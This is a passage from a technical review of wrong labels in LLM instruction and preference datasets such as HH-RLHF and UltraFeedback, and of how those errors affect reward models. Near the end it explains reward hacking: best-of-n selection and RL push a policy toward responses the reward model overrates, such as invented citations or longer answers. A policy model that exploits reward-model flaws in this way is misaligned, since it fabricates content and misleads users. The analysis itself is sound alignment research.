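REALM uses a kind of information that the other methods ignore, namely who supplied each label. It applies to tasks with a fixed list of $K$ possible answers, and gives each annotator $i$ a reliability $\beta_i$ between 0 and 1. The probability that annotator $i$ gives the label $y$ to question $Q$ is

$$p_i(y) = \frac{1-\beta_i}{K} + \beta_i\,P_\theta(y \mid Q)$$

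An annotator with $\beta_i = 1$ answers as the model would, and one with $\beta_i = 0$ guesses at random. Training adjusts the model and all the reliabilities together to make the observed labels as probable as possible. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this multiplies each label's push on the model by a weight:

$$w = \frac{\beta_i P_\theta}{\beta_i P_\theta + (1-\beta_i)/K}$$

Suppose there are four options and the model gives the observed label a probability of 0.05. If the annotator's reliability is 0.9, the weight is 0.64, so the model still learns a good deal from the disagreement. If the reliability is 0.1, the weight is 0.02 and the label has almost no effect.

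Unlike the filters above, REALM has been tested on data where the researchers knew which labels were wrong. Ghiasvand and colleagues simulated three annotators on five multiple-choice datasets, each labeling a separate part of the data, and trained Flan-T5 models with 80 to 780 million parameters. Across different error patterns and annotator reliabilities, REALM beat ordinary fine-tuning in 152 of 162 settings, by 5.0 points on average. On a science dataset where the annotators were right 90%, 10% and 10% of the time, it estimated reliabilities of 0.84, 0.02 and 0.02.

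The largest gain came on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense. With the same three annotators, 63% of the labels were reversed. The largest model scored 26.3% after ordinary fine-tuning, well below chance, and 76.5% with REALM. The labels alone were not enough to identify the reliable annotator, because the two unreliable ones mostly agreed with a reversed answer key. REALM probably identified the reliable one using the model's knowledge from pretraining. If so, it could rely on the wrong annotators on a subject where the model has little prior knowledge or has learned the same misconception.

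Tests on real crowd labels gave smaller gains. The researchers selected the annotators who agreed most and least with expert labels, which favours REALM because it detects differences between annotators. On three such datasets, with one label per item, REALM scored 2.8 to 7.7 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning. With several labels per item, it beat the best alternative by 0.7 to 2.3 points. It made almost no difference on a fourth dataset, whose trained annotators were about equally good. REALM can't be applied directly to most of the responses in Alpaca, because they are free-form and have no fixed list of options.

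### A recent comparison

Han and Huang compared five ways of choosing 10% of a dataset, including their own weighted in-context influence (wICI). wICI measures how much an example lowers the IFD of related examples when it is added to the prompt as a demonstration. NUGGETS also tests examples as demonstrations, but on one fixed set of tasks. SelectIT uses a model's uncertainty about its own ratings. The table shows wins minus losses against a model trained on the full dataset, as a percentage of prompts, with GPT-4.1-mini as judge.

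| Method | Alpaca-GPT4, Llama 3.1 8B | Alpaca-GPT4, Mistral 7B | WizardLM, Llama 3.1 8B | WizardLM, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFD | 19.8 | 24.8 | 18.6 | 29.4 |
| DEITA | 7.6 | 9.9 | 11.4 | 14.0 |
| NUGGETS | 13.3 | 20.1 | 13.3 | 24.9 |
| SelectIT | 14.6 | 22.7 | 17.6 | 28.1 |
| wICI | 21.5 | 26.1 | 16.9 | 30.8 |

DEITA ranks last here, but its scores did far better than IFD in the earlier test on the noisier pool. In both papers, the researchers' own method ranked first or close to it. The datasets may explain part of the reversal, because Alpaca-GPT4 has better responses than the noisier pool, and Han and Huang removed low-quality WizardLM examples before they began. IFD seems reasonable for choosing among mostly sound examples but poor at finding defective ones.

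The judge's ranking also does not reflect losses on particular skills. On Alpaca-GPT4, selecting data by IFD lowered Llama's score on the BBH reasoning tasks from 40.9% to 35.5%, while DEITA left it unchanged.

On Alpaca-GPT4, the 10% of examples with the highest IFD and the 10% with the highest unweighted influence shared only 10.1% of their members, which is what chance would produce. Yet models trained on examples selected by IFD and by wICI, a weighted version of influence that limits similar examples, did about equally well with the judge. It therefore seems unlikely that the result depends on a distinct set of good examples that either score identifies. Random subsets might have done nearly as well, as they did for the six methods that Xia and colleagues tested, but Han and Huang's main comparison does not include one.

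A medical test of wICI did include random selection, with each method choosing 30% of a dataset of health questions. Llama scored 65.3% on the medical part of MMLU when trained on the wICI subset, compared with 45.7% for the random subset and 71.3% for the full dataset. The random score is surprisingly low, and an average over several random draws would have made it easier to interpret. The full dataset's higher score suggests that filtering removed some useful medical knowledge.

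### What filters lose

A filter can remove some kinds of task more heavily than others. AlpaGasus removed 88% of Alpaca's coding examples, keeping 85 of 718, compared with 82% of the dataset overall. The model trained on the filtered data showed no advantage in coding, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the missing examples. IFD has a stronger bias. Its top 5% of Alpaca consists largely of requests to write stories, make lists and explain concepts, while the bottom 5% has many requests to rewrite, edit, classify or translate a sentence. An edited sentence mostly repeats the original, so it is easy to predict from the instruction and gets a low score even when the example is good.

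This bias could make a filter look better at removing errors than it is. Das and colleagues found more errors in closed questions than in creative tasks, so a filter that favours stories would lower the measured error rate even if it could not detect wrong answers. It would also leave the model with fewer training examples of questions that have a definite answer.

Even a fairly accurate judge discards many correct responses. Suppose that 10 of every 100 responses are wrong, and the judge rejects 8 of those and 9 of the 90 correct ones. Filtering lowers the error rate from 10% to 2.4%, but more than half of the rejected responses were correct. The correct responses it rejects are unlikely to be a random sample of all the correct ones, because a judge makes most of its mistakes on difficult questions, specialist subjects and events after its training. The GPT-4 judge that accepted the claim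 that nobody had shot Trump might well have rejected the true answer.

Filtering with a judge model that consistently makes the same factual error can make a dataset worse. If 70% of the answers about Australia's capital are Canberra and 30% are Sydney, a model trained on them that picks the most probable answer will still be right. A judge that scores Sydney as correct might keep every Sydney answer and reject nine-tenths of the Canberra ones. Sydney would then make up 81% of the remaining answers, and a model trained on those would learn the error.

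## How many labels in public preference datasets are wrong

A preference label can be wrong even when both responses are sound, so filtering out bad responses, as is done for instruction data, doesn't catch every error. Many experiments use HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022, or UltraFeedback, whose scores come from GPT-4. Published estimates of the faulty share of HH-RLHF range from 7% to over 40%, mainly because they count different things, from labels that every checker rejects to chosen answers that are false.

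### How the two datasets were made

For HH-RLHF, crowd workers chatted with a language model that gave two replies at each turn. In the helpfulness part, they asked for help and picked the better reply. In the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply, which the published dataset lists as the rejected one. A worker who forgot to pick the more harmful reply would flip the label. The workers had no strict definition of "helpful" or "harmless", and they had to pick a reply even if both were bad.

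Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowd workers about 63% of the time. If both groups flipped labels at random at the same rate, each would have flipped about 25% of them, compared with 16% for the labelers of Ouyang and colleagues. Differences in taste could again explain some of the disagreement.

Cui and colleagues built UltraFeedback in 2023 by collecting four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts from a pool of language models. GPT-4, rather than human raters, critiqued each response and gave it an overall score and separate ratings for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Developers turn these scores into comparisons, usually by making the highest-scoring response the chosen one. Errors can arise when GPT-4 misjudges a response, when a program records its score wrongly, or when the conversion turns a tiny difference in scores into a definite preference.

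### Reward models that dispute the labels

Rereading all 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF would take people a long time, so auditors often use reward models to find pairs in which the rejected response scores higher than the chosen one. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) used eight reward models that rank high on a public benchmark. The table shows the percentage of pairs for each number of models that agreed with the human label.

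| Models that agree with the label | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| 1 to 3 | 30.9 | 14.2 | 18.7 |
| 4 to 7 | 38.7 | 36.6 | 37.2 |
| All 8 | 22.3 | 42.4 | 37.1 |

Most of the models therefore disputed about 26% of the labels. All eight disputed the label for a pair in which a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The chosen reply suggests talking with the dog and letting it say what it needs, and the rejected reply suggests a bed or toys. The right label is less obvious in another pair, where only a few models agreed with the human choice. The user asks which dog breed is the smallest. The chosen reply admits to not knowing, and the rejected reply asks whether the user has a specific type of dog in mind.

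Two other audits also arrived at about a quarter. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) used an ensemble of ten reward models trained on HH-RLHF itself, each with the data in a different order. For each pair $i$, with chosen response $y_{w,i}$ and rejected response $y_{l,i}$, the audit averaged the ten margins:

$$\bar m_i = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\big[r_k(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r_k(x_i,y_{l,i})\big]$$

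The average was negative for about 25% of the pairs. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) examined a single reward model trained on HH-RLHF and other data. The model ranked 26% of the pairs in the opposite order from the human label.

These figures are less independent than they look. Ten models trained on the same labels share any systematic error in them. If crowd workers regularly preferred confident false claims, all ten models would learn that preference, and the average margin on those pairs would stay positive. Models trained on other data avoid that problem, but as Yeh and colleagues note, these are typically trained on datasets like UltraFeedback, so their assessments of human labels partly reflect GPT-4's preferences.

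Revel and colleagues also compared the labels with GPT-4 Turbo's judgements. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with 86% of the human labels that their reward model agreed with both before and after training on HH-RLHF. It agreed with only 34% of the labels that the reward model disagreed with both times. Wrong labels would produce this pattern, but so would a preference common among language models and not among the crowd workers. Revel and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to ambiguous pairs.

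### What people found when they reread the pairs

Yeh and colleagues had three people relabel 160 pairs, 40 from each row of the table above. Unlike the original workers, these annotators could answer that both replies were good or both were bad. They agreed with the original label more often when more of the reward models agreed with it, so the models' votes are evidence of whether a label is correct.

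The researchers then looked for causes in the pairs where all eight reward models and most of the annotators rejected the label. They classed 64% as plain mislabeling. In another 18%, both replies were harmful, false or irrelevant, and the rest involved subjective questions or different standards. Even if the annotators had rejected every label that all eight models rejected, plain mislabeling in those pairs would affect only about 4.6% of the dataset (64% of 7.1%). That figure is based on a very small sample, and it leaves out mistakes in pairs where at least one model agreed with the label.

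The annotators often answered "both are bad" for harmlessness pairs on which the reward models were split. This explains much of the low agreement in the harmlessness column, because when a choice between two harmful replies is forced, there is little basis for ranking one above the other.

In *Wait, that's not an option* by Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024), three annotators checked the chosen answers to 50 knowledge questions from a filtered part of HH-RLHF and found over 40% of them wrong. Because the sample is so small, the sampling error is about 14 percentage points either way. The result also applies only to questions of this kind. It is consistent with the finding in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that people's preference scores under-represent factuality.

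A preference label can be correct even when the chosen answer is false. If the correct mean is 6.8, and the chosen reply gives 6.4 while the rejected one gives 12, the label marks the better reply. DPO would then move the model toward the smaller mistake. The harm is greater when developers also use the chosen responses for instruction tuning, as Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) did with HH-RLHF in *RLTHF*, because the model is then trained to reproduce 6.4. Letting raters write a third answer avoids the problem, and Góral and colleagues point out that Meta did this when it collected comparisons for Llama 3.1.

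### The 2026 audit of the test pairs

HH-RLHF also has 8,552 test pairs, which researchers use to measure reward models. A wrong label there lowers the score of a reward model that prefers the better response. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) flagged 450 of these pairs because their labels fit poorly with those on similar prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each flagged pair with the similar pair that contradicted it most, and judged whether either label was wrong.

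Gemini confirmed 191 labeling errors. In one, a user who has had a few drinks asks whether it is safe to drive. The chosen reply suggests trying to drive as a test, while the rejected reply offers to call a car and advises against driving if the user feels drunk.

The 191 errors come only from the small part of the test set that Gemini examined. Gemini judged the label wrong for 31.5% of flagged pairs and 18.4% of randomly chosen pairs. The rate for random pairs is more representative of the whole dataset. If that rate held across the test set, about 1,570 labels would be wrong. Two random samples of the training data gave rates of 14.9% and 19.7%.

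Song and colleagues also gave the 450 comparisons to Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8. At least two of the three models confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed only 38. Gemini reported a wrong label in 38% of the comparisons, Llama in 35% and Claude in 25%. All three gave the same verdict on 48%, somewhat more than the 33% expected if they had given verdicts at random at those rates.

The estimate depends heavily on how strict the test is. Of the 191 labels that Gemini judged wrong, all three models agreed on only about a fifth. If the same share held for random pairs, their error rate would fall from 18.4% to about 4%. This is only a rough indication, because the researchers did not run all three models on random pairs.

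Song and colleagues also asked two Qwen models and a Gemma model which response was better in every test pair. The models disagreed with the human label 35% to 39% of the time overall, close to the 37% for Anthropic's researchers, and 87% to 95% of the time on the 38 unanimous errors. Song and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly reflect what language models have in common. Still, those 38 test labels are the most likely to be wrong, and some of the mistakes matter, as in the example about drinking and driving.

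### UltraFeedback's scoring error and corrected versions

In 2023 Argilla, a company that makes data annotation software, found hundreds of UltraFeedback responses that had the top overall score of 10 next to a very negative critique. Many of these scores should have been 1.

The error did unusual damage because developers build the comparisons by treating the highest-scored response as the chosen one. Suppose four responses deserve scores of 1, 6, 7 and 8. If the program records the 1 as a 10, the worst response becomes the chosen one, and any comparison made with it is flipped. Ordinary noise in GPT-4's scores would mostly swap the responses scored 7 and 8, which does little harm.

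UltraFeedback's developers later corrected the scores. Argilla released its own comparisons, based on the average of the four separate ratings instead of the overall score. It also released a version without the prompts that UltraFeedback took from the TruthfulQA test. Training on a test's questions can give a model a misleadingly high score on that test, though including these prompts did not make any label wrong.

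Two versions of UltraFeedback can disagree even without a recording error. If response A has an overall score of 8 and an average rating of 4.25, and response B has 7 and 4.5, A is the preferred response in the version that uses overall scores, and B is preferred in the version that uses average ratings. Two papers that report training on UltraFeedback may therefore have used different labels. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) collected both ratings and rankings of the same responses. The ratings and rankings sometimes contradicted each other, whether they came from people or from a model, and the responses in those cases seemed closer in quality than the others.

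Argilla's corrections didn't revise GPT-4's own judgements, so they don't show how many of the remaining labels are right. Comparisons of GPT models with people give some idea. In the *SEAL* data, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with HH-RLHF's crowd workers on roughly 70% of the pairs where it had a preference. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed with each other at a similar rate, though on different data. A single model's errors are also more likely to be systematic than a group of labelers' errors.

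Human raters can miss false claims too. Song and colleagues also audited HelpSteer2, in which people rated responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. One response listed studies that the researchers could not verify, and it received a 4. Another response, to a similar request, contained equally unverifiable statistics and received a 1.

### Raters who contradict themselves

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18.6% of harm labels change when inconsistent raters are removed. This figure does not describe HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. The analysis required datasets in which the same person had rated the same or similar content more than once, so the study used PRISM and PluriHarms, where people give scores on a numerical scale.

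Some raters gave very different scores to the same or similar material. One PRISM rater scored the same polite reply to "Hello" three times, as 10, 50 and 100. A PluriHarms rater scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls as 100 for harm, and a reworded request for much the same thing as 0. In PRISM, the same person's scores for nearly identical material differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases. In PluriHarms, 16.7% of the scores for prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points.

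The majority verdict about harm changed on 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts after Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters. Raters who were more consistent than the median gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so less consistent raters tended to be more lenient, and their inconsistency did not simply cancel out.

That doesn't show that the new verdicts are correct. A rater who gives nearly everything 100 will look very consistent, which could produce part of the link. Removing raters at random would also reverse some narrow majorities. A person whose scores drift can still rank two responses the same way each time, so these rates don't measure how often people reverse their comparisons. The main lesson for comparison data is that asking the same person twice reveals errors that a single label can't. HH-RLHF was not designed to include such repeats.

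### What relabeling achieved

If the disputed labels are mostly wrong, reversing them should produce a better model. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on HH-RLHF's original labels and flipped every label where it scored the rejected response above the preferred one, 25% of the total. They did the same for TL;DR, the summary comparisons from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, flipping 20% of the labels. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO on each set. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each trained model's responses with those of the same model before DPO, and the table gives the win rates in percent.

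| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's labels | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| Original human labels | 51.0 | 59.4 |
| Human labels after the flips | 55.7 | 60.2 |

The test used about 4,000 prompts per dataset, so the sampling error of a difference is around 1 point. The gain on HH-RLHF is well above that, unlike the gain on TL;DR. Xu and colleagues conclude that the flips corrected more labels than they spoiled. If so, more than half of the flipped labels were originally wrong, which would mean at least 12.5% of all labels in HH-RLHF were wrong.

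The conclusion is plausible, but the researchers used a model to choose the flips and do not report having people check them. After the change, every training label matched one reward model's rankings. Such labels are more consistent and therefore easier to learn, which could raise the win rate even if many flips were mistakes. The judge was also a language model, but training on a model's labels does not always raise the win rate with such a judge, since DPO with GPT-4o's labels did slightly worse than DPO with the original human labels.

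The rest of the *RLTHF* experiments used the flipped labels as ground truth. So when the paper compares its method with full human annotation, a model had reversed a quarter of the "human" labels for HH-RLHF.

Song and colleagues made far fewer changes to their data and saw a much smaller improvement. They flipped 2,890 training labels that Gemini had judged wrong and dropped 974 pairs in which it had judged both responses faulty. Together these made up about 2.4% of the data. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO, and its implicit reward agreed with 68.45% of the original test labels after training on the uncorrected data, and with 68.55% and 68.96% in two runs on the corrected data. The two corrected runs differ by 0.41 points, nearly as much as the better run's gain of 0.51 points.

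The improvement was clearer on 142 test pairs whose labels Gemini had reversed. Over five short runs for each version of the data, the models trained on corrected labels averaged 71.9%, and those trained on uncorrected labels averaged 68.3%. However, Gemini corrected both the training and test labels, so some of this gain may come from learning Gemini's preferences.

Yeh and colleagues report that a Llama 3 model trained on their cleaned version, HH-Clean, won or tied 77% of comparisons with a model trained on the original, as judged by GPT-4. Because this figure includes ties, two equally good models would also score above 50%.

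### Why the estimates differ

HH-RLHF has no answer key, so an audit can only measure how often a label disagrees with another opinion. Let $e$ be the share of labels that are wrong, and $a$ the share of pairs on which the checker (a person or a model) picks the worse response. If their mistakes are independent, the share of disputed labels is

$$d = e(1-a) + a(1-e)$$

Auditors observe only the share of labels that a checker disputes, and estimating the share that is wrong also requires knowing how often the checker errs. When a checker disputes 26% of the labels, the share that is wrong is 26% if the checker never errs, 20% if it errs on 10% of pairs, 10% if it errs on 20%, and zero if it errs on 26%.

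Pairs with no right answer further raise the number of disputed labels. If half the pairs in a dataset were toss-ups with arbitrary labels, and 5% of the labels on the other half were wrong, a perfect checker that had to choose a side would disagree with 27.5% of all labels, but only 2.5% of all labels would be mistakes. Toss-ups could account for much of the quarter of labels that reward models disagree with, since Yeh and colleagues' annotators often judged both replies bad.

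The checkers also apply rules that the original workers did not have. Song and colleagues instructed Gemini to put harmlessness above helpfulness and to leave labels on toss-ups unchanged. The first instruction would make workers who put helpfulness first look mistaken, while the second should lower the error count. In this audit's random pairs, roughly 4% to 18% of HH-RLHF labels appear clearly flipped, depending on how many models must agree. Studies that assume 25% probably count many close calls as errors.

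All of these methods can also miss errors. If a crowd worker and a model both prefer a confident reply with an invented citation, nobody disputes the label. The true answers are easiest to miss on obscure facts, where the best evidence is still one check of 50 questions.

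## What flipped labels do to a reward model

A reward model trained on preference data with randomly flipped labels usually still ranks most pairs correctly, but its scores are closer together. If the flips follow a pattern, the reward model can learn to prefer the worse kind of response. Both problems matter more once developers select high-scoring responses or train a model to produce them.

### Why random flips shrink the margin

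Suppose that, without flips, raters would prefer response A to response B with probability $p$. With a flip rate of $\varepsilon$, the dataset lists A as the chosen response with probability

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon$$

The first term on the left covers labels for A that don't flip, and the second covers labels for B that flip to A. With $p = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the result is 0.74. The reward-model loss is lowest when $\sigma$ of the margin equals this observed probability, so the fitted margin falls from $\log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$ to $\log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05$. The table gives the fitted margin for three strengths of preference.

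| Flip rate | $p = 0.6$ | $p = 0.9$ | $p = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.41 | 2.20 | 4.60 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 1.52 | 2.11 |
| 20% | 0.24 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| 40% | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At any flip rate below one half, the reward model still scores the preferred response higher, but it becomes much less confident. Strong preferences shrink most, because at a 20% flip rate even a unanimous preference appears in only 80% of the labels. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive a formula for this effect and check it in a simulation with one pair of responses, one of which is always better. The reward model's probability for the better response settled near 80% when 20% of the labels were flipped and near 60% when 40% were.

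A reward model trained on flipped labels still learns the correct order only if it has enough data. Flipping a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels multiplies the gap between the observed probability and one half by $1-2\varepsilon$, so detecting the gap takes about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many comparisons, which is 2.8 times as many at a 20% flip rate and 25 times as many at 40%.

Flips that researchers add also combine with the errors already in the data. If 15% of the labels are wrong and a researcher flips 30% of all labels at random, 36% of the labels end up wrong.

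### Why a good reward model can score badly on a test

The same arithmetic applies to a test set with flipped labels. A reward model that is right on 90% of pairs matches 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the labels if 20% of them are flipped. A perfect reward model would score only 80%. If the reward model's mistakes are independent of the flips, its true accuracy is

$$\frac{\text{measured accuracy} - \varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

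Flipped test labels can make a reward model's measured accuracy lower than its true accuracy. A measured accuracy of 70% means a true accuracy of about 79% if 16% of the test labels are flipped, and 90% if 25% are.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, had GPT-4 relabel the HH-RLHF validation set. Their reward models scored around 70% on the original labels and around 80% on the pairs where GPT-4's label matched the original. Some of that difference is probably because pairs on which GPT-4 and the original annotators agree are easier.

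Random flips in the test labels lower every reward model's expected score without changing the models' ranking, but errors that recur in both the training and test labels can change it. In the same experiments, the standard reward model reached a higher peak score on the original validation labels than versions trained to resist wrong labels, but not on the two sets cleaned with GPT-4. The researchers attribute the higher peak to fitting the label noise.

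### When the flips follow a pattern

As with wrong answers in instruction data, a low overall error rate can hide errors concentrated on one kind of example. Suppose that in 5% of comparisons the user states something false, one response corrects it and the other agrees. If raters choose the response that agrees in 60% of these pairs and label everything else correctly, the overall flip rate is only 3%. But the correction's reward margin over agreement is $\log(0.4/0.6) = -0.41$, so the reward model learns to score agreement higher. Collecting more labels from the same raters would not change this.

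A test set labeled by these raters would not reveal the problem. The reward model that prefers agreement would match 98% of the labels, and one that always picked the better response would match 97%.

The same can happen with answers that are longer or sound more confident. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) studies label flips whose probability depends on features such as response length.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that a reward model can learn to prefer longer answers. The researchers tested a standard reward model on RM-Bench, whose hard section pairs good answers with worse ones that are deliberately longer and better formatted. The model picked the better answer in only 33.6% of these pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and 76.4% for the same model on the easy section. The researchers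 had not added any flipped labels to its training data. The result doesn't prove that raters had mislabeled many pairs, because correct labels can teach the same preference if longer answers are usually better in the training data.

### Experiments with known flip rates

In an early test, reward models appeared very tolerant of random label flips. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30% of the labels in four preference datasets and trained models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on the data. The models kept 78.9% to 95.4% of their peak accuracy, and the researchers concluded that flips hardly matter until they reach 30% to 40% of the labels.

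Measuring the share of accuracy a reward model keeps makes the loss from flipped labels look small, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. A reward model whose accuracy falls from 70% to 63% keeps 90% of its accuracy but loses about a third of its advantage over guessing. The weakest result, 78.9%, came from Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF.

Shen and colleagues also found that the predicted probabilities moved toward 0.5 as flips increased, consistent with the formula. This happened faster on HH-RLHF than on some other datasets, which they take as a sign that its labels were already noisier. On UltraFeedback, 30% flips reduced the calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, from 0.183 to 0.086, because the original model was overconfident and the flips lowered its confidence. But a low calibration error does not make a reward model useful, since a model that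 always outputs 0.5 can have a calibration error of zero.

Newer tests report the accuracies themselves. Duan and colleagues trained standard reward models from two base models, each with about 2 billion parameters. They used 40,000 or 400,000 comparisons, with and without 25% of the labels flipped. They tested the reward models on held-out comparisons from the same source and on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models.

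| Base model and test | 40,000, no added flips | 40,000, 25% flipped | 400,000, no added flips | 400,000, 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1, held-out pairs | 68.8 | 66.0 | 72.1 | 69.5 |
| Gemma 1, RewardBench | 64.5 | 61.1 | 68.2 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 2, held-out pairs | 74.5 | 71.2 | 76.6 | 74.5 |
| Gemma 2, RewardBench | 75.7 | 67.5 | 77.5 | 76.4 |

With ten times as much data, flipping labels lowered the RewardBench score by about 1 point, instead of 3.4 and 8.2 points. Training on the large flipped set worked at least as well as using the small set without added flips, which supports the view that random flips average out.

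Incorrect labels also lowered the accuracy of a larger model. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.3% on RewardBench when its training labels were intact, 75.7% when half of them were random, and 53.2% when all were random. A random label is right about half the time, so randomizing half the labels is roughly comparable to flipping 25% of them.

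In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two reward models on HH-RLHF with up to half the labels flipped. The 86-million-parameter model's accuracy fell by 0.9 points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%, but its average margin had already halved at a flip rate of about 16%. The 2-billion-parameter model's margin halved at about 33%. If a model fits the labels exactly, the margin on any pair should halve at a flip rate of 25% or lower, so the larger model's result probably also depends on how long it trained.

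Flipped labels can change a reward model's rankings more than its accuracy. With 10% of the training labels flipped, the smaller model ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from a model trained without added flips, although some of these changes may come from randomness in training. The smaller model also relied more on length, with the correlation between a response's length and its score rising from 0.16 without added flips to 0.29 with 30% flips.

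Wu then flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, which nearly destroyed both models' ability to rank responses. Flipping the 30% with the largest margins did much less harm. This difference is surprising because labels on close pairs should carry little information. Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained a reward model only on pairs with average margins near zero, and it did no better than guessing. Wu's result needs independent confirmation before anyone concludes that errors on close pairs are the most harmful.

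### What happens when developers optimize the score

Best-of-$n$ selection is the simplest way to use a reward model. A language model writes $n$ responses to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Shrinking all the margins doesn't change which response it picks, because only the order matters. In reinforcement learning, halving every score has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Developers can correct for the smaller scores by lowering $\beta$.

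Errors on particular responses are harder to correct, because optimization seeks out whatever the reward model overrates. Suppose 1% of a model's responses contain an invented citation, and the reward model scores these above all others. The chance that best-of-$n$ returns one of them is $1 - 0.99^n$:

| Number of responses ($n$) | Chance of returning an invented citation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 20 | 18% |
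| 64 | 47% |
| 405 | 98% |

This error would barely lower accuracy on a test set, since few test pairs would include such a response. Reinforcement learning can amplify it in the same way. The optimal policy for the penalized objective multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales, where $r$ is the response's score and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and an invented citation adds 0.5 to the score, all else being equal. The odds of a response containing one then rise by a factor of 148, so if 1% of responses had one before training, 60% would have one under the optimal policy.

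Wang, Liu and colleagues measured how adding flipped labels affects best-of-20 selection. GPT-5 compared each selected response with the language model's default output. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the selected response won.

| Base model | Dataset | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | HH-RLHF (helpfulness) | 80.0 | 78.3 | 69.7 |
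| Llama 3.2 3B | TL;DR | 79.4 | 76.4 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | HH-RLHF (helpfulness) | 63.4 | 55.5 | 43.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | TL;DR | 81.3 | 76.2 | 63.3 |

Selection still helped in most cases with 40% of the labels flipped, but much less than before. The Qwen3 result on HH-RLHF fell below 50%, so the selected responses were worse than the default ones.

A reward model's own scores do not show when flipped labels have made it fail. Wu used reward models trained at different flip rates to choose among 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and rated the choices with a reward model trained without added flips. At a 50% flip rate, selection did not improve the ratings, yet the flipped-label model's own scores kept rising as it chose from more responses. The rating model was trained on the same dataset, HH-RLHF, so it would miss any systematic error in the original labels.

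Duan and colleagues found a similar gap without adding flipped labels. They used three reward models to choose from up to 405 responses and had a larger reward model rate the choices. The standard reward model scored its own choices higher than the other two scored theirs, but the larger model rated the standard model's choices lowest.

### Using score gaps to adjust training

A reward model's margins can also help identify the labels that harm it. Wang, Zheng and colleagues averaged the margins of ten reward models, as in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They sorted the HH-RLHF validation pairs by average margin and compared the original labels with GPT-4's in groups of 500. The two sets of labels agreed on 95.6% of pairs in the group with the highest margins, 54.4% in the group with margins closest to zero and 16.4% in the group with the lowest margins.

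The researchers then trained a separate reward model on each tenth of the training data. Models trained on the two tenths with the lowest margins did worse than guessing, but after they flipped those labels, the same pairs were about as useful as ordinary data. The tenth with the highest margins did not produce the best reward model, because the model fitted those pairs quickly and then overfitted.

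To use this information in training, the researchers replaced each label with a target probability $\alpha = \sigma(\bar m)$, where $\bar m$ is the pair's average margin. With $m$ for the margin of the model in training, the loss on a pair is

$$-\alpha\log\sigma(m) - (1-\alpha)\log\sigma(-m)$$

In one HH-RLHF pair, a user asks how to study efficiently. The chosen reply is "That's a tough one," and the rejected one gives useful advice. The pair's average margin is −5.86, so $\alpha$ is about 0.003 and the loss pushes the advice's score above the chosen reply's. For a pair with a margin near zero, $\alpha$ is about 0.5, and the loss pushes the two scores together.

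Standard training on the original labels reached its best validation accuracy after about 4,500 steps and then declined sharply, while training with the adjusted targets remained stable. The adjusted reward model also gave better results when used for reinforcement learning with Llama 2 7B. On 100 harmful prompts, GPT-4 Turbo chose the response from the model trained with the adjusted reward model 69 times and the response from the model trained with the standard one 7 times. On 100 ordinary requests for help, it chose the former 24 times and the latter 16 times, with 60 ties.

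The adjusted targets also change how strongly the reward model learns from correct labels, so the gain may not come entirely from correcting flipped ones. But flipping only the labels with the lowest margins gave a similar result on harmful prompts, 66 to 10, and no advantage on requests for help, 20 to 20. In this experiment, wrong labels therefore seem to have mainly worsened how the model handled harmful prompts.

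This method depends on the ten reward models being right more often than the labels they disagree with. The adjusted targets would preserve any systematic error that all ten models learned from the labels.

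## What flipped labels do to direct preference optimization

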